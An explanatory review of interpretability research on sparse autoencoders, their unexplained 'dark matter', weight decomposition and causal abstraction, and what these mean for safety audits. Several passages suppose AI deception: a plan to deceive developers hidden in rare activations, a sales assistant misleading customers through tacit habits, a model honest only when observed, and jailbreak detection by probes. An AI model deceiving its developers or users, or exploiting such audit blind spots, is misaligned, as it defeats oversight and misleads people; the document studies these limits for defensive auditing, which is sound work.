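Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders, build this idea into training. They divide the latents into groups and require the first group to reconstruct the activations alone, the first two groups to do so together, and so on. Suppose the data contains nine objects, made from three colours and three shapes, and the first group has six latents. Using each latent for one colour-shape combination would leave three objects without a latent, while using them for the individual colours and shapes would cover all nine. Nesting also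 discourages absorption. If "starts with L" is in the first group and "lion" is in a later one, the first group can only represent "lion" properly if the "starts with L" latent is active.

The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues isn't a fair test of nested dictionaries, because its features were independent and had no hierarchy to find. Nested dictionaries did no better on it than most other dictionaries, recovering somewhat more of the moderately common features but losing some of the most common ones. The merging that Leask and colleagues observed is a better objection to them. Einstein belongs under both "scientist" and "German", so even a hierarchy that fits the model's concepts may not be a tree with one way of dividing each branch.

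Another reply is that the autoencoder is splitting a curved feature into pieces. For example, if latents are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one is active at a time, seven latents leave a squared error of up to 0.19, fourteen up to 0.05 and twenty-eight up to 0.01. Adding latents always reduces the error, so there is no correct number of them. If the features were seven separate directions instead, adding latents beyond the seventh would not reduce the error.

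Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the whole shape, and their strengths vary smoothly along it. For a circle, two latents could be enough, with an offset to keep both strengths positive.
- Shattering: different latents cover different parts of the shape, with little overlap. A weekday circle might have one latent for each day.
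- Dilution: many redundant latents overlap along the shape, and no small group accounts for it.

In artificial data containing circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, the shapes were captured best when an intermediate number of latents could be active at once. They shattered when very few could be active and were diluted when too many could.

Real autoencoders mostly produced dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs, including a nested one, on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years, a good reconstruction needed many more latents than the concept's shape had dimensions. For years, some latents activated on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. Latents of either kind are hard to interpret without looking at the others.

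This could explain why dictionaries disagree. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between autoencoders when they compared individual latents, but on inputs from one of the known shapes, each autoencoder's latents as a group arranged the values in much the same way. To find such groups without knowing the concept in advance, they looked for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and also found a shape for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They also tested grouping latents by similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle. It worked poorly, although the comparison covered only three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

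Curved features probably don't explain all the instability. Bhalla and colleagues mostly chose concepts with a natural scale, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 were often about word fragments and punctuation. There is no obvious reason for those to lie along a curve. The example with three latents in a plane also shows that a flat region is enough to make dictionaries disagree.

### How an auditor can use a list that isn't unique

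Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and trying several. This is reasonable for an auditor looking for one worrying representation, since one good example is enough even if no other autoencoder contains it.

An auditor who finds nothing can train more autoencoders, but how much this helps depends on how likely each run is to find the relevant latent. Five independent runs have an 83% chance of finding it at least once if each has a 30% chance, but only a 23% chance if each has a 5% chance. The GPT-2 results suggest that many latents turn up in either nearly every run or almost none, so the average overlap between two runs is a poor guide to how much a third would help.

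### Which findings count against features themselves

A finding is strong evidence against a true list of features only if it would be surprising in a model that had one. Most of these findings would be unsurprising in such a model. The sparsity penalty produces combinations and absorption even when the separate features are real. In artificial data that researchers had built from known features, autoencoders missed most of those features and gave unstable results for others. These results count against sparse autoencoders as a way of finding the list. The results with random networks and random directions count against the scores that researchers use to judge autoencoders.

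The disagreement between autoencoders is still some evidence against realism. Suppose someone gives even odds that a model has a single true list of features. They think today's autoencoders would have an 80% chance of disagreeing this much if the list exists, and would be certain to if it doesn't. Seeing the disagreement should lower their probability that the list exists from 50% to 44%. Agreement would have been much more informative, and realists had hoped to see it.

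The latents that do recur are some evidence for realism, but they need the same check as the interpretable ones. Latents for single words in a random network would presumably also recur across seeds, because the words are the same each time. Recurrence is stronger evidence when switching the latents off changes the model's predictions, as it did in GPT-2.

Curved concepts are the one case that counts against the view that each feature is a single direction with its own entry on the list. The evidence for them doesn't depend on autoencoders, since researchers also used a probe to move a model's answers around the weekday circle. Feature splitting barely affects the weak linear representation hypothesis, because much of the evidence for it, including the Othello experiments, came from probes and edits. Splitting matters most for enumerative safety, because even if a complete list of a model's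 features exists, an auditor with one autoencoder's dictionary has no good reason to think the dictionary is that list.

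## What is in the part that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

Even if every latent in a dictionary had a clear and correct label, part of the model's activations would remain unexplained, because the latents never reconstruct them fully. Researchers call the leftover error term "dark matter", and an auditor who reads only the latents does not examine it.

### Two measures of the gap

The first measure compares the error with the activations themselves. If x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector x, the share of variance explained is

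$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where Var adds up the variances of all the vector's entries. The second measure concerns the model's behaviour. Researchers put x̂ in place of x while the model runs and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually report the loss recovered:

$$1-\frac{L(\hat{x})-L(x)}{L(0)-L(x)}$$

Here L(x) is the model's normal prediction loss, L(x̂) is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L(0) is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, the loss recovered is 97%. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which raises the loss less. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 90%.

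An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction and still make the model much worse. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues' finding that inserting the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4 raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

The two measures can also rank autoencoders differently. *ReSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders on what is left of a model's activations after subtracting a linearly predictable part. These autoencoders explained less variance than ordinary ones, but preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

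### What larger dictionaries find and miss

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) reported how much its dictionaries missed. The three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, covered the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

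Concepts that came up more often in text were more likely to have their own latent. A dictionary with N working latents had an even chance of including a concept that occurred about once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but about 65% of them were never active in a test on 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working latents. It therefore had an even chance of including a concept that occurred roughly once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

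A missing latent doesn't always mean missing information. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Even so, the team thought it was probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features. It expected that finding them all in every layer with its current methods would take much more compute than training the model had, which it called untenable.

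Later work at Anthropic used transcoders, which learn to imitate what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) compares the published results. In an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents, each able to write to several layers, accounted for 61% of the influence flowing from input to output. The other 39% passed through error terms at some point. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, accounted for 37%.

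Much of that improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error term. If every step avoided the error terms with the same probability, the scores would correspond to about 81% per step for the shorter paths and 76% for the longer ones. In a separate study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that their method gave a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of these figures updates the 65%, because they are shares of different things.

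### How much of the error is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the error has any structure. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors each from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ran them through autoencoders released by other teams. They then fitted linear regressions to predict the error from the original activation vector and tested them on held-out vectors.

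Predicting the error this way helps to distinguish missing latents from latents that fail to activate on weak inputs. If a dictionary has no latent for some direction, the error contains everything the activation vector has along that direction, and a linear map can copy it exactly. But suppose the dictionary has a latent for the direction that activates only above a strength of 0.5. The error is then 0.4 at a strength of 0.4 and zero at 0.6, which no linear function can match.

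Engels and colleagues summarise the result by saying that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its squared length can be predicted linearly. Across all the autoencoders they tested, the scores ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. The vector score is an average over the vector's entries, and Shi and colleagues point out that entries with little variance count as much as entries with a lot. The score can therefore differ from the share of the total error that is predicted. If one entry has a variance of 9 and a score of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and a score of 0.1, the average is 0.5, although the prediction accounts for 82% of the total variance.

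Missing features would explain why a linear map can predict the error's squared length. Suppose the error consists of two features at right angles, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The squared length is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, and the dot product of the error with (2, 3) equals the squared length in each case.

Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well. This suggests that some contexts are hard for sparse autoencoders of any size to reconstruct.

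If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and exactly half of that is linearly predictable, the other half is 10% of the total variance. Engels and colleagues call this part nonlinear error. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed fixed. So if a larger dictionary left only 15% unexplained, the nonlinear part would still be about 10%, and the predictable part would have shrunk from 10% to about 5%.

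For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Shi and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and they caution that it doesn't rule out a better method.

The nonlinear part also differs modestly from the predictable part in other ways. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

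Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear part of the error. The first, gradient pursuit, keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best latents and strengths for each activation vector. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. The second predicted the error from the reconstructions of model components just before the layer. This accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part, depending on the component, which is at most 1.4% of the total variance if the nonlinear part makes up 10% of it.

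### What the residue could be

At least five explanations are compatible with some of these results, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | As dictionaries grow | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | The error keeps falling | Training on a narrower range of text helps |
| A dense component, spread over many directions at once | The error levels off while the number of active latents is fixed | Allowing more active latents helps |
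| Curved or multidimensional features | The error keeps falling, but many new latents cover old concepts more finely | Groups of latents trace out a shape |
| Errors introduced by the autoencoder | The error levels off for a given design | A better encoder or training method helps |
| Computation with no feature form | No particular pattern | Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal it |

Rare features are the best explanation for the part that shrinks. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders only on medical text. On medical text, these autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. Many of their latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. These results would be expected if general-purpose autoencoders had too few latents to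 cover medical concepts. But the comparison also favoured the medical autoencoders, because they were tested on the kind of text they had trained on.

Rare features alone would give no reason to expect a floor on the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues, who first reported one, suggested that activations might contain something like random noise, which a few latents can't summarise, and tested the idea on artificial Gaussian noise. According to Shi and colleagues, the error on this noise fell with dictionary size to the power of −0.04, compared with −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2. Doubling the dictionary would reduce the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on GPT-2. An unstructured component could produce a floor, but this doesn't show that language models have such a component.

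Curved features don't necessarily create an error floor either, since adding latents along a curve keeps reducing the error. They could still make the error fall slowly, because thousands of added latents might represent finer pieces of concepts the dictionary already covers.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors that the autoencoder introduces. To check whether their method could identify such errors, they used an autoencoder's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature in them. They then added noise to these activations to represent a dense component, and to the autoencoder's reconstructions of them to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method didn't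 work as expected.

The failure of gradient pursuit is some evidence against this explanation, because a better search should have removed the encoder's mistakes. But a better search can't correct bad directions in the dictionary, which the previous section gave good reasons to expect. The last row of the table differs from the others because it could remain a problem even if the autoencoder explained 100% of the variance. A model may act on knowledge for which it has no separate variable, as the next section discusses, and that knowledge would not appear on the list of features.

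### Does a small residue matter for safety?

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) computed a direction for every word in a model's vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. It then split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder.

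The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. In a task about categories, swapping this part for the same part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Anthropic also reports in its summary that a model unable to use such representations still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

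The directions were chosen for their effect on the model's output, so some difference was to be expected. The models are also proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. More importantly for dark matter, the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders miss this part of the activations. It does show that a small component can have a large effect, so we can't assume that an unexplained 10% matters little.

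Autoencoders can also use many latents on a direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a layer where the direction with the most variance had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents on that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Rare events are especially easy to miss in an average. Suppose a plan to deceive the developers is active on one token in a million and makes up half the variance there. If every token has the same total variance, the plan accounts for 0.00005% of the variance overall. A dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variance could miss the plan completely, and the average loss would barely change.

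None of this is evidence that the residue contains such a plan, since models have residue whether or not they have a harmful goal. Much of it probably supports ordinary abilities. Shi and colleagues recount a study of subject-verb agreement in a small model, in which removing the error terms severely disrupted the model. But the residue does make a search that covers only latents less likely to detect a harmful plan, so a clean result is less reassuring. It is less of a problem for a linear probe, which reads the whole activation vector.

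To link the residue to a dangerous behaviour, researchers would need to experiment on a model when they already know what triggers that behaviour. They could take two similar prompts, only one of which triggers it, and split the activations for each into a reconstruction and a residue. They would then combine the reconstruction from the harmless prompt with the residue from the triggering prompt. If the model misbehaves, and residues from unrelated prompts don't have this effect, the residue contributes to the behaviour.

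Engels and colleagues recount that autoencoder errors once seemed to damage a model's predictions much more than random vectors of the same length. The gap disappeared when researchers instead compared the errors with differences between real activation vectors. Detecting a property in the errors with a probe wouldn't show that the latents missed it, because the error depends on the whole activation vector and can carry traces of properties that the latents capture well.

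The closest existing example is refusal. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on a model's pretraining text had no latents for refusing requests, while autoencoders trained on chat data did. The gap was in the autoencoders' training text, and researchers could fill it because they knew what was missing and where it would appear. Auditors looking for a goal that nobody intended would have to guess which text brings it out.

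## Could a model compute with something other than a list of features?

Smith doubted the strong linear representation hypothesis largely because a model may have knowledge or goals for which it has no variable. There are also two arguments that, even if a model has plenty of linear features, researchers may be unable to find them by decomposing its activation vectors.

### Goals and rules without a variable

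Smith's argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly when a distinct part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell might stand for a price. Dennett argued that a system can also represent something tacitly, by behaving as if it knew a rule or had a goal even though no part of it stands for that rule or goal.

Many animals, and even bacteria, act as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents this goal. Imagine a bacterium whose only rule is to keep swimming if the sugar concentration is rising and otherwise turn in a random direction. It will tend to end up where there is food. The only entry in a complete list of its internal variables would be "sugar is rising", which isn't a goal.

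Knowledge can also be tacit. AlphaZero, a chess program, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through the moves that could follow. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep leads to positions that the network rates higher. Researchers could read the network's evaluation of a single position and see which move the program chose. But the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search, and there may be no variable that represents it.

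Smith also uses a regress argument. Saying that a chess player finds a legal knight move by consulting a board in their head leaves nearly the same problem, because the player still has to find a legal move on that board. A second inner board would only postpone the problem, so some process must eventually produce legal moves without consulting anything further. Similarly, saying that a model recognises Arabic because its Arabic feature is active explains little. The feature might respond only to the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar. Researchers have to examine the computation that activates it to find out which.

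The regress argument shows that some processing works without a further representation behind it, but it doesn't show which processing does. A language model could still have an explicit variable for deceiving its user, but Smith argues that it may not need one to deceive. For example, training might teach an AI sales assistant to change the subject when customers ask about faults, quote only favourable reviews and mention fees last. Together these habits would mislead customers, yet an auditor might find only harmless-looking variables, such as one for "the customer asked about faults".

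The auditor could catch this by testing what customers end up believing, or by examining what each variable causes. Searching for a "deception" feature wouldn't work, even with a better autoencoder. In the earlier example with a 10% prior probability of a harmful goal, suppose 30% of such goals were tacit and the search missed all the tacit ones. The probability of a harmful goal after a clean result would then be at least 3.2%.

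But a fixed set of habits would probably fail in situations unlike the training data. To deceive people flexibly, a model would have to keep track of what is true and what the user believes, and it may well store both in variables that auditors could find.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that methods like sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations, which give a short description of the activation vectors, instead of features of the model, which are the variables that give the simplest account of how it computes.

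A network with two neurons shows how the latents a sparse autoencoder finds can differ from the variable the network uses. The network computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the neurons' activations are (3, 0) for x = 3 and (0, 3) for x = −3. A sparse autoencoder would find one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, because only one latent then has to be active at a time. Both latents have a clear meaning. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two activations, which it reads along the direction (1, 1). This sum is the absolute value of x, so the layer's output is the same for x and −x.

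Apollo's example uses ten neurons to approximate x². The next step reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and the other nine dimensions are by-products. A large network could run thousands of such calculations on overlapping sets of neurons. An autoencoder might then find many directions that almost make sense but have a confusing relationship to the next layer.

Activations can also contain patterns in the data that the model never uses. If a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model processes them independently, an autoencoder will still describe the curve. The interpretable latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks are probably an example, since those networks had learned nothing. Even if a model uses a curve, it may divide it differently than an autoencoder does. The autoencoder might cover the curve with 500 latents, while the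 model uses 100 directions and packs them closely only where later layers need precision.

Smith's coloured shapes raise a similar problem, and changing the sparsity penalty won't reliably solve it. A single red square takes one active entry with combined latents and two with separate latents for colour and shape. But if a layer represents all nine combinations of colour and shape at once, combined latents need nine active entries and separate ones need only six. Which list is sparser therefore depends on how many combinations the layer represents at once, not on whether later layers read colours, shapes or combinations.

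Other researchers accepted many of these examples but thought the conclusion too pessimistic. One suggestion was to edit each direction and see whether the model's output changes. This test would reveal a curve that the model ignores, but it doesn't always reveal that the units are wrong. In the two-neuron network, removing the "positive" latent changes the output for every positive number, so the latent would pass.

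Another reply was that a list in the wrong units can still be useful. Someone who finds a latent for red squares has learned that the model represents both redness and squareness, and can use later layers to work out how it combines them. Apollo's researchers answered that the same applies to individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. They also argued that if identifying the features requires later layers, the activations alone are not enough. But they agreed that their examples don't prove the approach hopeless.

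Slightly wrong units may not matter to an auditor looking for one worrying representation, but they matter more for predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs. For example, someone who thought the two-neuron network distinguished positive from negative numbers would wrongly expect later layers to treat the two differently.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, described a case in which no single dictionary fits, even if researchers know every direction the model uses. The model recognises a thousand animals and stores them in a fifty-dimensional space. Each of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, has its own direction, and each animal's direction is a combination of these attribute directions. The thousand animals fit because their directions can overlap slightly, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.14 if they are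 random.

Suppose there are only two of these attributes, with size along (1, 0) and furriness along (0, 1), and that "bear" lies along (0.8, 0.6). When the model processes text about a bear, its activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that connects furry animals with allergies reads the furriness direction and gets 0.6. A circuit that stores the fact that bears hibernate reads the bear direction and gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The model therefore uses both furriness and "bear" as variables, and both are linear.

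An autoencoder has to write the activation vector as a sum of its latents. It can use 1·bear or 0.8·size + 0.6·furriness, but not both, because they would add up to (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then the furriness latent has a strength of 0.3 while the allergy circuit reads 0.6. The other 0.3 comes from the "bear" latent, because size has no furriness in it.

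The choice of dictionary determines how complicated the model looks. Suppose there is one circuit for each animal and one for each attribute, and every animal has at least a little of every attribute. Ignoring interference between animals, the number of connections from latents to circuits would be:

| Dictionary | To the 1,000 animal circuits | To the 50 attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
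| Animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes | 50,000 | 50 | 50,050 |
| Both, at half strength | 51,000 | 50,050 | 101,050 |
| No shared dictionary: each circuit in its own terms | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |

Putting both kinds of latent in one dictionary, the most obvious repair, produces the most complicated description. All 1,050 features can be linear and one-dimensional, and there can be a single correct list of them, without the activation vector being the sum of the features on that list. We would have to assume separately that the features add up to the activations, because this doesn't follow from each feature having a direction.

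Some researchers objected that the attributes are the real features and the animals are only combinations of them, since the model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if they had all the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that this doesn't make the attributes a good basis for understanding the animal circuits. One can also describe everything a network does in terms of individual neurons, but that isn't very helpful either. He added that the problem would remain even if the model gave each animal its own random component in fifty further dimensions.

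Bushnaq expects such cases to be common, because there is little reason for different circuits to use the same dictionary. But this is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often this happens. A good place to look would be the Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues broke down into science, German and other parts, since some of GPT-2's circuits might read "Einstein" while others read the parts.

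### Decomposing the weights

If different circuits call for different descriptions of the same activations, researchers could start from the circuits instead. A model's weights specify its computations, so splitting the weights into simple parts might reveal which directions each computation reads and writes. Goodfire's *VPD explainer* compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

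Each part is usually a rank-one matrix, which reads how far an activation vector extends along one direction and writes the result along another. One part could read furriness and another "bear". Both can be on the same list because the parts have to add up to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to add up to the activations.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced the first version of this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components that give the shortest description of the machinery used on each input. It estimates from gradients which components matter for an input, then trains those components to reproduce the network's output on their own. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged this impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.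 Their replacement tests components by switching random selections of the others partly or fully off. It was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models, but these models were only slightly larger than those used before.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposed all the weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The result had 9,972 working parts, of which the model used about 205 on an average token. While the decomposition was being trained, an adversary searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts whose partial or full removal would do the most damage. This guards against mislabeling parts that cancel each other out. Removing two such parts together would change nothing, so a simpler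 test might label both unimportant even if the model needs each one to balance the other.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one general mechanism with many specialised copies, the inactive copies would distort the output whenever the test switched them back on. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, and the decomposition always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents.

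How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are switched on:

| Parts switched on | Prediction loss | Training compute at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with some importance on that token | 2.94 | 11.8% |

An explanation that uses only the important parts therefore loses much of what the model learned. But it covers all the model's layers at once, whereas the autoencoder that reduced GPT-4 to a comparable 10% replaced only one layer. The decomposition also resists only a weak adversary. After searching for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the adversary could make the output differ from the original by 0.83 (in KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions), and after 160 steps by 25.3. Bushnaq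 and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right level.

One of their case studies suggests that small circuit diagrams can be misleading. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. The researchers found 14 parts that could make this prediction with everything else switched off. But the prediction failed completely when an adversary could switch other parts back on. A search that required the prediction to survive such changes kept 158 parts. The researchers say in their forum summary, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of smaller networks that others have found without an adversarial test.

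The parts don't always match units of the architecture. One pair of parts makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two weakens this effect in all of those heads. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated things, so being rank-one doesn't guarantee that a part has a single meaning.

Editing the parts is a more practical check. Bushnaq and colleagues took a part that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, to make the model predict a surprised face. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that training worked better when restricted to a single part whose label mentioned only German. These are encouraging signs that the parts correspond to something in the model, but neither shows that the list of parts is unique.

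In the forum post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call their approach more or less ready for models people care about, but they have not yet demonstrated it on a large model. People would also still have to interpret the parts. Researchers can see from a weight matrix that a model separates A from B, but whether this is dangerous depends on what A and B are, which they learn by looking at the texts that activate each part. The method might list every habit of the misleading sales assistant, but somebody would still have to recognize that together those habits mislead people.

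### Causal abstraction and the case for simple maps

In causal abstraction, researchers write down an algorithm that could solve a task, then test whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as a matching change inside the network. This lets them study one computation without first listing every feature.

For example, a network might receive four items and have to answer yes if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on one input where both pairs match, so the correct answer is yes, and on a second input where the first pair doesn't match. They copy the part of the activations thought to store the first comparison from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes to no. Interchange intervention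 accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

To find the right part of the activations, researchers usually learn a map that converts them into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves the task fits almost any network that solves it.

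The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. If each activation vector identifies its input, the map can look up the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the reverse map can choose any activation vector that makes the network give the required answer. The agreement between network and algorithm then comes from the map and shows little about how the network solves the task.

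Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. The swaps worked perfectly with a flexible nonlinear map, even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. The linear map became nearly perfect only by the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

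The difference matters because a linear map can compute very little. It can rotate or stretch the activations, but it can't check whether two names are the same, just as a linear probe couldn't combine two variables to find the colour of an Othello piece. When swaps succeed through a linear map, the network has probably done most of the calculation. This gives researchers a reason to prefer linear explanations even if they think the strong linear representation hypothesis is false, because linearity limits how much computation the explanation can add to what the network does.

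Using only linear maps isn't a perfect safeguard. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they can also learn part of a task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. When a linear map fails, researchers can't tell whether the network lacks the variable or stores it in another format, as the small recurrent networks did with their onion representations.

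One compromise is to allow a particular curved format when there is a reason to expect it, and then apply stricter checks, such as running the same method on a random network or testing the map on examples it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy fell sharply. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have stayed accurate.

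Auditors need some such limit. Suppose one algorithm answers honestly, and another answers honestly only when observed. If both give the same answers on a set of tests, an unrestricted map could fit either algorithm perfectly to the same model, so a perfect score would not be evidence of which one the model uses.

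## Do safety methods work while the nature of features is unsettled?

Researchers can test a safety method before they agree on what features are. They give it a task with known answers, such as picking out harmful requests, and compare it with a simpler method. A method based on features can fail this test for three reasons: the model doesn't store the concept along a direction, the tool doesn't find the direction, or someone mislabels it.

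Comparing latents and probes can help show whether a failure comes from the label, the dictionary or a nonlinear feature. Suppose the latent labelled "harmful request" fails to activate on most harmful requests. If another latent in the same dictionary activates on them, the label was wrong. If no latent does, but a linear probe on the full activation vector detects them, the dictionary is probably at fault. Nonlinearity becomes the likely explanation only when linear probes fail and a nonlinear one succeeds. Even then, researchers may have probed for the wrong concept, as they did with the colours of Othello pieces.

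### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders are better than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). An ordinary probe can use every direction in the activation vector, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful autoencoder latents to avoid this and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

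They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

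The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a full linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, to about 0.95. At that level, the probe puts roughly one harmful-harmless pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original activations. Some of the useful information must therefore have been in the autoencoder's error term, where no selection of latents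 could recover it.

This is good evidence that the tool is poor, but that may not be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even within the model. In that case, even a perfect dictionary couldn't capture it with a few latents. The linear probe's success doesn't rule this out, since a probe can add up many weak signals. Monitoring only requires detecting harmful intent, so the study is encouraging for monitoring whichever explanation is right.

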